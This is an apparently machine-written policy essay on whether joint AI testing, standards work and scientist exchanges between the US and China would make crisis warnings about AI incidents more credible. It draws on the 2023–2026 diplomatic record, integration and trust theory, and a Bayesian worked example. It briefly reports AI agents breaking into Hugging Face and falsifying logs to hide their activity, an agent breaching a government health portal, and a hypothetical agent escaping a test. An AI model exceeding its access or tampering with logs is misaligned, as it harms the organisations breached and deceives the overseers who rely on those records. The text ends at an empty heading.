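# Routine technical cooperation on AI and trust between rival states in a crisis

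## Rival states, AI incidents and the official contacts that exist

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by acting on its own, for example by writing and running code, opening web pages or logging in to services. An agent from a company in one country can end up inside computer systems in another, either because somebody sent it there or because it went beyond what its developers intended. Officials in the second country then have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether to treat the intrusion as an accident or an attack, and the logs may not be enough to tell which it was. The people who know most are engineers and officials in the country the agent came from, and if that country is a rival, there is good reason to doubt their explanation.

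Two breaches by AI agents in 2026 made this a practical matter. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on models from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported both incidents as background to American and Chinese plans for an incident hotline. Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally, so no government had to consider whether a rival had attacked it. Chinese officials would have had to consider that possibility if the portal had been China's.

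Some specialists think governments should prepare for a crisis through ordinary technical work with rival states. On this view, engineers and scientists who test models together, draft standards together or visit one another's laboratories would build relationships and a shared vocabulary that officials could use in an emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, makes the closely related argument that the United States and China need a habit of talking before the first crisis arrives.

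### What counts as routine technical cooperation

Routine technical cooperation means that specialists from two states repeatedly work together on a technical task in ordinary times. In AI, it takes three main forms.

- **Joint testing.** Teams from two or more states evaluate AI models by an agreed method. They settle which tasks to give a model, under what conditions, and how to score the answers, and then they compare results.
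- **Standards work.** Specialists draft common definitions, measurement methods and requirements, usually in the committees of an international standards body.
- **Scientist exchange.** Researchers study, work or present their findings in the other country.

An arms control agreement limits what a state may build or deploy, whereas both governments can read the results of a joint test and carry on as before. Diplomats represent their government's interests, while engineers at a joint test are there to get a measurement right, though they may also have instructions from their governments. A hotline stays open for emergencies and requires nothing of either side in between. The incident channel that the United States and China have been discussing, a standing arrangement for one state to warn another of a serious AI incident, is closest to a hotline.

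Practitioners also sort contacts by who attends. Track One talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks are unofficial but attended by officials, and Track Two talks are between private experts. Any form of technical work can fall under any of these tracks, depending on who takes part. A test run by two government institutes is a Track One contact even if no diplomat takes part.

*International AI safety dialogues*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that organisers of unofficial expert meetings use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not say who said it. It also suggests that organisers consider keeping the guest list confidential, which lets people speak more freely but gives outsiders less reason to take the meeting seriously. As a compromise, it proposes publishing some of the names, and perhaps a readout, so that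 everyone can see that experts in both countries worry about AI risks.

By contrast, almost everything in the official US–China record on AI is Track One diplomacy or a promised hotline. Technical work hardly appears in it until November 2026, and then only as something American officials expected.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in November 2023 in Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times describes the meeting as the first high-level talks between the two countries on the dangers of AI, and reports that Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting an emergency channel. The two governments announced a telephone line for AI accidents nearly three years later.

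The leaders authorised a first round of talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large US delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The public statements were warmer. According to Geopolitechs' newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American readout called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese one added "professional", but the two sides produced no joint statement and no cooperation project.

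Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two reasons why the Geneva talks disappointed. He said Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a model able to do any intellectual task a human can) was the main thing to worry about, so talk of losing control of it seemed remote from how China was using AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts the second reason. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China trails the frontier because it lacks computing power, not interest. Both accounts come from the American side. If Sullivan is right, more technical contact might have given the two sides a shared understanding of the risk. Further explanation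 would have changed little if Remler is right, because the Chinese side already understood the risk well enough and preferred to talk about chips.

A third explanation is the make-up of the delegations. Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, with support from the science ministry and the technology regulators, while the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. On this reading, the Chinese government saw the talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, much as it had once treated climate talks, while the Americans saw them as a specialised meeting on risk. Geneva was therefore a poor test of routine technical cooperation, since the specialists who attended had not been given a shared task.

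Biden and Xi reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons at a summit in Lima in November 2024. In a statement quoted by Geopolitechs, the White House announced that both governments saw a need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the systems that detect an attack and carry information to a leader. A government could use AI in those systems and still leave the decision to a person.

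Sullivan called Lima "a breaking of the seal" and says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. By his account they were not very interested, and for more than a year the two governments' dealings over AI were mostly about chips and computing power.

### The channel returns, May to September 2026

Mythos, a model built by the American AI company Anthropic, revived the idea of an emergency channel. People across industry and government regarded the model as an unprecedented cyberweapon. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over it in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions of such a channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper at the time that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China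 on governing AI.

The agenda had also shifted since Geneva. On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state" actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). Rival governments can discuss criminals with a hacking tool more easily than a rogue system that one of them built. Trump sounded less sure, telling Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor. On 19 May a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue at that point.

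Late on 25 September, to accompany Xi's visit to Washington, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It formally announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI), with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a separate bilateral communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the wording. China's foreign ministry confirmed the outline the next day, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reported a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

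Trump then told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up," reasoning that the United States was leading and a leader does not share. The channel might survive that attitude, since a warning about an incident can be short and still be useful. Joint testing would be harder, because two teams using a common method to evaluate models must show each other a good deal about how they evaluate. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He still thought dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, meaning an agreed practice that lowers the risk of misreading the other side.

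### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. His statement came closer to describing technical cooperation than any earlier one in this record. Exchanging practices is still a modest step, because each side could describe its methods without ever running a test with the other.

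Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported both the objection and Xi's appeal in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

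On 20 November, Trump and Bessent each described what the presidents had agreed. Trump told the press that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that he gave no details of their content, their timing or how they would apply. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him first as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not.

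The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, VOA reported, so there is no text to settle which he meant. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, pointed out that China's foreign ministry wrote in its account of the meeting that AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. Volný also asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The Lima statement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but it was in writing.

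### What is public about the channel

When US officials announced the US–China channel for AI incidents, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger it or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's Axios report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The presidents' teams were due to discuss the details in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Jornal do Comércio. KJZZ, VOA and The Straits Times covered the outcome of the meeting, but none reported a threshold, a responsible office or a staff for the channel. A fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year may follow in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

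Part of the difficulty is domestic, because officials cannot warn a foreign counterpart about an incident that a company has kept to itself. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on when to notify each other.

The two militaries already meet on a regular schedule. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that a crisis communication working group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Under a separate maritime safety agreement, officers met in Hawaii in May and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the same days as the presidents' meeting. In Shanghai they reviewed how written rules for encounters at sea and in the air had been applied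 over a year, and chose topics for 2027. As far as is publicly known, the AI channel has no written rules and no practice to review.

Even with staff and an agreed threshold, the channel would only deliver a message. Suppose an American official uses it to report that an AI agent now inside a Chinese hospital network escaped from a test and that nobody sent it there deliberately. The official in Beijing has to decide whether to believe this and, if so, persuade superiors who have never met the caller. Would years of joint tests, standards committees and laboratory visits make that official more likely to believe the message, and would the Chinese government then act differently?

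## The argument that technical work prepares states for emergencies

The idea that engineers could make such a warning easier to believe is older than AI. It draws on three theories of how technical work changes the way states treat each other. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, attributed this change to the habit of solving practical problems together. Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, attributed it mostly to organised interests such as trade unions and business associations. His son Peter Haas attributed it to experts who agree on how a problem works. None of them set out to explain how rival states talk during an emergency, so an argument about emergencies has to add its own premises.

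### From shared railways to shared knowledge

Mitrany published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, during the Second World War. He wanted states to hand particular tasks, such as running railways or shipping, to international agencies instead of drafting a world constitution. Each agency would have whatever powers and members its task required. He expected that as people came to rely on the agencies, frontiers would matter less to them and a war would disrupt more of their lives. This is functionalism, the theory that states which cooperate on practical tasks gradually become less inclined to conflict. Mitrany (1948) wrote in *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." He complained there that reformers would sooner fight over a theory than work together on a problem.

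Ernst Haas turned this into a theory about politics, known as neofunctionalism. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six West European states put two industries under a common authority from 1952. His central idea was spillover, the spread of cooperation from one task or field to another, especially from technical to political matters. A common market in coal works badly if each country's railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so states that share the market come under pressure to agree on transport too. Companies, unions and parties that gain from the arrangement then lobby for more of it. In 1958 Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre" (quoted in Niemann and Schmitter 2009).

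Nobody proposes a new central authority above Washington and Beijing, so spillover is the only part of neofunctionalism that could apply to them. Even neofunctionalists were unsure how far the European experience would apply elsewhere. In *International Integration*, Ernst Haas (1961) asked whether techniques developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could be used in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo. Rival powers are a harder case for the theory, because the six members of the European Coal and Steel Community were already military allies or soon would be.

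Peter Haas was less interested in loyalties than in how policymakers reason. The opening essay of a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy there. Its members share four things:

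- **Values.** They hold principles in common that give them a reason to act.
- **Causal beliefs.** They agree on what produces the problem, and so on which policies would change it.
- **Tests of validity.** They use the same criteria to decide whether a claim in their field is sound.
- **A policy aim.** They direct their professional skills at the same set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

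Haas defines an epistemic community narrowly. In the international politics of whaling, he contrasts whale biologists with the managers of the whaling industry and with environmental campaigners. All three groups wanted something from policy, but only the biologists counted as an epistemic community, because their goals rested on shared beliefs about cause and effect. If new findings undermined those beliefs, Haas expects they would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would keep lobbying. AI evaluators from two countries who use the same test software would meet the definition only if they also agreed on which model behaviours are dangerous, what leads to them, what test result would prove it, and what governments should do.

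His causal sequence has three stages: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Uncertainty arises when a state's success depends heavily on what other states choose, or when an action has many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Leaders in that position look for experts who can explain the problem. The experts' interpretation rules out some options and helps leaders work out their own interests. In the case of the ozone layer, the experts framed the problem and identified specific policies for governments to adopt. Institutionalisation follows when members of the community take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views can keep shaping policy after the original uncertainty has faded.

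If American and Chinese institutes tested AI models together for ten years, Mitrany would look for a service that both societies had come to depend on, such as a shared list of known model failures. Ernst Haas would look for companies that wanted one test instead of two and lobbied both governments to protect that test. Peter Haas would look at whether the evaluators agreed on what a test result means and whether ministers consulted them. Any one of these could happen without the others.

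### The five premises

To get from a decade of joint tests to a changed decision in a crisis, all of the following have to be true.

1. Routine technical cooperation creates lasting ties among people who will matter in an emergency.
2. It also creates shared terms and methods.
3. The ties outlast a political break between the two states.
4. In an emergency, officials can reach these people, and their governments let them speak.
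5. Decision-makers believe what these people say, and a government decides differently as a result.

If an AI agent turns up inside a Chinese hospital network, premise 1 requires that an American and a Chinese evaluator know each other and that one of them now works close to the people deciding how to respond. Premise 2 requires that both mean the same thing by "escaped from a test". Premise 3 might fail months before the incident if one government cancels the tests in a dispute over chips. Premise 4 can fail in an afternoon if a ministry orders its staff not to answer calls. Premise 5 requires a senior official to hold back a response because of what the evaluator reports.

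Premises 1 and 2 have some support in the theories. Mitrany and Ernst Haas both expected repeated work to change attitudes, and Peter Haas's definition of an epistemic community includes shared tests of validity. The argument adds premises 3 to 5. Functionalism and neofunctionalism describe slow change over years, mostly among states that are getting on better, and barely cover a weekend when two rivals suspect each other of an attack.

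Peter Haas writes that it often takes a crisis or shock to overcome habit and send leaders to the experts. But the problems he had in mind, such as ozone loss and trade rules, gave governments months or years to take advice. He also limits the information experts supply to accounts of how physical or social processes work, and expressly excludes guesses about what other states intend. In the hospital case, the most important question is about intention. An evaluator could explain whether an agent of that type can leave a test environment without instructions. If it can, an accident is more plausible, but someone could still have sent this one.

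Haas also cites research finding that heads of state who had to make quick decisions affecting survival in crises relied on simplified pictures of the situation and strongly resisted changing them. So a crisis may make leaders look for advice but also make them worse at taking it. Haas reports disagreement about which effect is likely to be stronger. Organisation theorists expect leaders to defer to whoever can offer credible technical advice, while political theorists expect them to accept only advice that helps them do what they already wanted.

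### Cross's revision of the theory

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) is the fullest attempt to update Peter Haas's theory, and it brings the theory somewhat closer to the argument about emergencies. Cross argues that epistemic communities vary in strength, whereas scholars had treated them as either present or absent. She suggests that a cohesive community has more influence than a divided one, and proposes four measures of cohesion: how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. A community need not score highly on all four. She emphasizes meeting face to face, especially informally and in small groups, because people form strong ties that way.

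Her best examples come from the European Union. To protect their group, senior EU military officers often stay away from a meeting when their capitals have sent rigid instructions that go against the group's consensus, and send their deputies to read the instructions out. This is a striking example of professional ties affecting behaviour, but these officers serve governments in the same union, and their deputies still deliver the instructions.

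Cross departs from Haas on uncertainty as well. She sees it as a near-constant condition of international politics, so expert communities are always at work, not only after a shock. A crisis may make governments more likely to consult them without making their advice more likely to succeed. She adds that to have a legitimate voice when a crisis strikes, an actor "may have already had to establish itself beforehand". This is the closest any of these theorists comes to saying that routine work prepares states for emergencies, but she makes the remark in passing and offers no case to support it. She also leaves the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis for future research.

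The size of the literature is also a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, counted 638 works citing Haas's essay and found that few identified a community by its four shared beliefs. Most used the term loosely for any group of experts giving policy advice. A study showing that a government listened to some scientists therefore does not show that a cross-border community with shared beliefs influenced the government.

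### Objections

Governments pay for joint tests and choose who attends, so the specialists may only be repeating their government's position in technical language. Cross reports this criticism from the political scientist Ronald Krebs, who asks whether such experts reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests more than their expertise. There is some evidence that they partly do. Dunlop describes a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union by Mitchell and colleagues, which found that national context and left–right values both affected the policies they preferred. Her own research on growth hormones and on rbST, a biotechnology product for raising milk yields, found that expert communities in the EU and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently. The two sides, though friendly, then used their experts to justify different policies.

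Haas replies that social pressure on experts is real but does not always determine their conclusions. For instance, atmospheric scientists employed by industry stood by their findings on ozone against their company's immediate economic interest. This example is less reassuring about states, since a government can punish a dissenting scientist more severely than a chemical company can. Haas mentions Trofim Lysenko, whose false theory of heredity the Soviet state imposed on its biologists, but treats the case as a pathology.

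Cross replies instead that it hardly matters who first brought a group together. Governments often assemble experts who later develop views and loyalties of their own, and experts inside government have easier access to decision-makers. In a crisis, relying on experts inside government involves a trade-off between premises 4 and 5. An official from a state institute is easier to reach, and the minister is more likely to listen to them, but the other side has more reason to suspect that the minister wrote the message.

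A second reason for doubt is that spillover from technical cooperation tends to stall where security is at stake. The six states that formed the coal and steel authority also signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, but France's National Assembly rejected it in 1954, two years after the authority began work. Peter Haas, reviewing early studies of cooperation in technical fields, reports that governments were no more willing to give up autonomy there than in matters of security, and became less willing once they noticed the political drawbacks. Research on ties between officials of different countries similarly found that the ties weakened as an issue became more prominent, and an AI incident that might be an attack would become prominent within hours.

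Defenders can point out that the argument about emergencies does not need spillover. Evaluators can stay in touch and pass on a truthful account of an incident even if their governments never cooperate on anything else. Experts can also have some influence on security policy. Emanuel Adler's study of arms control, in the same special issue as Haas's essay, credits a group of American specialists with shaping policy on missile defence. But these points offer little reassurance, because the finding about prominence concerns the ties themselves. If officials stop talking to their foreign counterparts whenever an issue reaches the top of the agenda, premise 4 fails in an emergency, when those ties are most needed.

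Another possibility is that peace causes cooperation rather than the reverse. Governments permit joint work when relations are good, and good relations also make crises easier to settle, so joint work and settled crises would appear together even if the work contributed nothing. The US–China record is consistent with this. American officials first spoke of exchanging methods for testing models in November 2026, after Trump and Xi had already met twice that year. Haas's advice on method suggests how to tell the difference. He recommends comparing countries and organisations where a community was active with those where it was not, studying the periods before and after its activity, and asking which other outcomes its influence ruled out. The most informative cases are those in which relations collapsed. If the technical ties collapsed at the same time, they probably depended on good relations.

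Peter Haas concedes the last objection. He writes that transnational networks influence the form of specific policies, but that the distribution of power between states still strongly affects how far governments act on experts' preferences. His example is John Ikenberry's study of Anglo-American planning for the post-war economy, which found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. Adler and Haas (1992) conclude the special issue with *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*. They add that experts' influence lasts mainly through the institutions they help create, and that international cooperation may depend on whether states use their power to support the practices experts have developed.

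Experts may still have some influence in an emergency. Haas argues that after a shock, leaders may not know which course would serve their own power, so they have less reason to ignore advice. A Chinese leader who cannot tell an accident from an attack does not yet know whether retaliation would be in China's interest. But if the leader already has a reason to seek or avoid a confrontation, an evaluator's opinion will probably have little effect.

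### Why a chain of premises is fragile

Even if each of the five premises is likely, all five together may not be. If they are independent, meaning that whether one holds has no bearing on the others, the probability that all five hold is the product of their separate probabilities. To illustrate with invented figures, if each premise has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five hold is about 0.59. At 0.7 each, it is about 0.17. For all five to have an even chance of holding, each needs a probability of about 0.87. A single weak premise can also make the combined probability low. If four premises have a probability of 0.95 and the fifth has 0.3, the result is about 0.24.

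Joint testing can still be worthwhile if the figure is low, since a one-in-six chance of preventing a war would justify many laboratory visits. But a low figure means that evidence for premises 1 and 2, which are the easiest to observe, cannot replace evidence about the other premises.

The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because not all the premises are necessary. A written glossary could help a duty officer who has never met anyone on the other side, so shared terms might be useful even if every personal tie had lapsed. A programme with many participants also has spare contacts, so a retired evaluator may get through when serving officials cannot. Spare contacts help less if a single ministry order can silence everyone.

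The most doubtful assumption is that the premises are independent. The state of relations between the two governments affects almost every step in the chain, including whether tests continue, whether staff may answer a call, and whether anybody believes them. When premises tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold goes up. If five premises, each with a probability of 0.7, always held or failed together, the chance that all five hold would also be 0.7. But some premises may make others less likely. An evaluator who has become close to colleagues in a rival state may lose the trust of security officials at home as a result, so success on premise 1 could lower the chance of premise 4.

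Suppose relations are good half the time and bad the other half, and each premise holds with probability 0.95 in good periods and 0.45 in bad ones. Assume that the premises are independent within each period. Each one still holds 70% of the time on average, but all five now hold together about 40% of the time instead of 17%. Nearly all of that comes from the good periods, when all five hold about 77% of the time. In the bad periods, when an official is most likely to mistake an accident for an attack, all five hold about 2% of the time.

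## What kind of trust technical contact can produce

In the hospital case, a Chinese official might be certain that the American evaluator on the line is honest and still reject the message, because somebody in Washington could have lied to the evaluator. The official trusts the evaluator but distrusts the United States, and these are different kinds of trust. Whether technical contact can satisfy premise 5, that decision-makers believe the messenger, depends on which kind they need.

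### Four beliefs that share a name

Confidence in a person's honesty is the belief that they will not say something they think is false. Confidence in a colleague's competence is the belief that they can do the job, such as working out from a server's logs how an agent got out of a test. Confidence in an organisation is the belief that it will follow its procedure, for instance by reporting an incident within a day whoever is on duty. This is separate because an honest and skilled evaluator may work for a chaotic institute. Finally, a government holds beliefs about another government's intentions, particularly whether it would take advantage of cooperation. These are separate too, because an agency can file every report on time for a government that is planning an attack.

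Familiarity is different from all of these. After five years of joint tests, an evaluator may know that a counterpart answers email at midnight and hates meetings. The evaluator may also know that the counterpart never admits when a model from their own country has failed, which is a reason for distrust.

Verification means checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) argues that verification requires some trust first. It defines a trusting act as one that accepts vulnerability, and a state that lets in foreign inspectors makes itself vulnerable. According to the paper, American governments in the Cold War mostly treated verification as a substitute for trust, demanding intrusive checks because they expected the Soviet Union to cheat. Its case is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the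 Soviet Union abolished their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had first accepted on-site inspections at a 1986 conference on conventional forces, over the objections of his general staff, defence ministry and security service. The chief of the general staff accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason".

Both accounts could be right about an AI incident. Server logs might let Beijing believe an American explanation without trusting any American. But Washington would have to hand the logs over, and they could reveal how an unreleased model works.

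### What evaluators can learn from working together

Joint testing should be good at building each side's confidence in the other's competence. If two teams run the same tasks on the same model and get different scores, they have to find out why, and by the end each team knows how careful the other is. A short laboratory visit gives much weaker evidence of competence.

Contact can also show whether an institute follows its procedure, if it has one. If two institutes promise to notify each other of every serious model failure within 48 hours, and do so thirty times, they have a record that a new official can read, which exchanging papers alone would not give them.

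Honesty is harder to observe, since people in technical work seldom gain much by lying to a foreign colleague. An evaluator who reports an embarrassing result about a model from their own country gives some evidence of honesty. In an interview published by the American economic policy group EIG (2024), the economist Ben Ho describes trust as a belief about whether someone is reliable, which becomes firmer as repeated dealings supply more information. But low-stakes dealings mostly show how someone behaves when little is at stake. After an intrusion, the evaluator's own government might press them to lie, as the Soviet state could press the scientists it controlled.

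Engineers are poorly placed to learn what the other government wants, which is the subject of the best-known formal theory of trust between states. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that a state trusts another if it thinks the other is likely enough to prefer returning cooperation to exploiting it. States can strengthen that belief with costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy state would be reluctant to take. His central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for mutual cooperation. He later applied the theory to Gorbachev, whose one-sided steps to disengage from Europe eventually reassured even very suspicious observers, because an expansionist leader would not have taken them.

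Routine joint testing is a weak signal in this sense. A government that meant to exploit the other side would also send evaluators, since the trips cost little and its people might learn something useful. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that an action is credible to the extent that it would harm a dishonest sender, whether or not it harms an honest one. He also gives three reasons why states find it harder to reassure than to threaten.

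- Reassuring actions often leave even a well-meaning state more exposed, so it may hold back, and then a hostile state can easily pass for a well-meaning one.
- A rising state may cooperate only because it is still weak, so its behaviour now is a poor guide to its behaviour once it is stronger.
- Observers may not know which issue a cooperative act concerns. If China let American evaluators test a new model, that might show that it feared losing control of AI, but it would reveal little about its plans for Taiwan.

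Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute over whether states can reassure one another at all. Offensive realists argue that states have to assume the worst about each other. Other scholars think a well-meaning state should always be able to find a signal that gives up enough to convince its rival without putting itself in too much danger. Routine testing would not satisfy either group. Letting foreign inspectors into a data centre might satisfy the second, but no state does that routinely.

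### Trust between leaders

Nicholas Wheeler, a British scholar of international relations, makes a larger claim for personal contact. His book *Trusting Enemies*, which Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) debate in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-4*, distinguishes calculative trust, a weighing of risks, from bonding trust. Bonding trust grows out of face-to-face meetings in which two leaders come to see each other as human beings with legitimate fears. When this trust is complete, each leader stops calculating whether the other means harm and so can read a peaceful gesture accurately. Wheeler divides trustworthiness into intent, integrity and the capacity to deliver on a promise.

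Wheeler's example of success is the relationship between Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan. According to Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev, after the two leaders' 1986 summit in Reykjavik Gorbachev never again spoke of Reagan in his inner circle as he had before. In 1987 he made three concessions that opened the way to the missile treaty. Sceptics reply that the Soviet economy left him no choice. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness mattered but point out that Gorbachev's closest rivals for the leadership would probably have chosen confrontation. They also concede that the two leaders still needed strict inspections to win over doubters in their own governments.

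Wheeler's other cases are less encouraging. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, came to trust each other and met in Lahore in 1999, but Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, wrecked the peace process by attacking Indian positions at Kargil. In the third case, the leaders of the United States and Iran never met. Janice Gross Stein, a Canadian political scientist, objects that the theory's conditions are so strict that it may hardly matter in practice. She also argues that bonding isn't always necessary. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely, yet on her reading Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977 convinced most senior Israeli leaders that he wanted peace. Wheeler disputes this example because Begin himself was not convinced.

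Evaluators who spend months on a joint test may well form closer bonds than leaders do at a summit. But trust between two people must still become trust between two states, which international relations scholars call the aggregation problem. Keren Yarhi-Milo, who reviewed Wheeler's work, says he has not solved it, and Wheeler agrees. Sharif could not win his own army's support even as prime minister, so an evaluator several ranks below a minister would find it much harder to turn personal trust into trust between states.

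### How far a message should move a government

Evaluators may only need to make one message more believable, and it is possible to work out by how much. They may not need to change what one government thinks of another in general. The figures below are invented.

Suppose the Chinese government thinks there is a 30% chance that the hospital intrusion was an accident, and then the Americans send the message "it was an accident". To revise its estimate using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the government needs to judge how likely the Americans would be to send this message if the intrusion was an accident, and how likely if it was an attack. Say these probabilities are 95% and 80%.

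Of 1,000 intrusions like this one, the government would expect 300 to be accidents and 700 to be attacks. The accidents would produce 285 true messages (95% of 300) and the attacks 560 false ones (80% of 700), so about 34% of the 845 messages would be true. The message raises the government's estimate that the intrusion was an accident only from 30% to 34%, because an attacker would probably have sent much the same message.

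If the message comes through a messenger the Chinese know and have tested, who would repeat a lie only 20% of the time, the 700 attacks produce 140 false messages. The 285 true messages then make up about 67% of all 425. If the Americans also supply records that the Chinese can check, and these cut that 20% to 5%, the attacks produce only 35 false messages and the true share rises to about 89%.

| How the message arrives | True messages | False messages | Chance that it was an accident |
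|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary official statement | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| Known and tested messenger | 285 | 140 | 67% |
| Messenger with checkable records | 285 | 35 | 89% |

The messenger can only help by making a false message less likely. Suppose that after an attack Washington would still want to lie 80% of the time, but the evaluator would stop three out of four lies, either by refusing to repeat the story or by noticing that it does not fit the logs. The rate of false messages would then fall to 20%. The evaluator needs honesty and some courage to refuse, and competence to notice. If the evaluator is well liked in Beijing but passes on whatever the ministry supplies, the rate stays at 80% and the Chinese estimate stays at 34%.

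Checkable evidence can make a message more credible than friendship can, even when the messenger is a stranger. If a stranger's records were good enough to cut the rate of false messages to 5%, the Chinese estimate would also reach 89%. But records can be wrong even when the people supplying them are honest. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents falsified logs, so an American institute could in good faith send Beijing a log that an agent had altered. Engineers who have worked together could agree in advance on which records each side would share and how to detect tampering, which may be more useful in a crisis than their friendship.

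Whether a 67% chance of an accident is enough to justify holding back depends on how bad each mistake would be. If holding back after a real attack would be three times as bad as retaliating for an accident, holding back is better only when the chance of an accident is above 75%. The tested messenger's 67% is below that threshold, but the records bring the chance above it.

A more suspicious government, starting at 5% instead of 30%, would be harder to persuade. The tested messenger would raise its estimate to 20% and the records to only 50%. In the extreme case, an official thinks a liar would behave exactly as an honest sender would, and so stays at 30% whatever message arrives. Reagan's first administration reasoned this way when it regarded even Soviet compliance with treaties as an act designed to hide cheating.

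People do not always follow Bayes' rule when deciding whom to trust. In an experiment in *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley 2024), some promises took more effort to send than others. Recipients were more likely to trust the promises that took more effort, but the people who sent them were not significantly more trustworthy. Years of travel and shared dinners could likewise raise officials' confidence in each other without making a false message any less likely.

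### Deceiving through a trusted route

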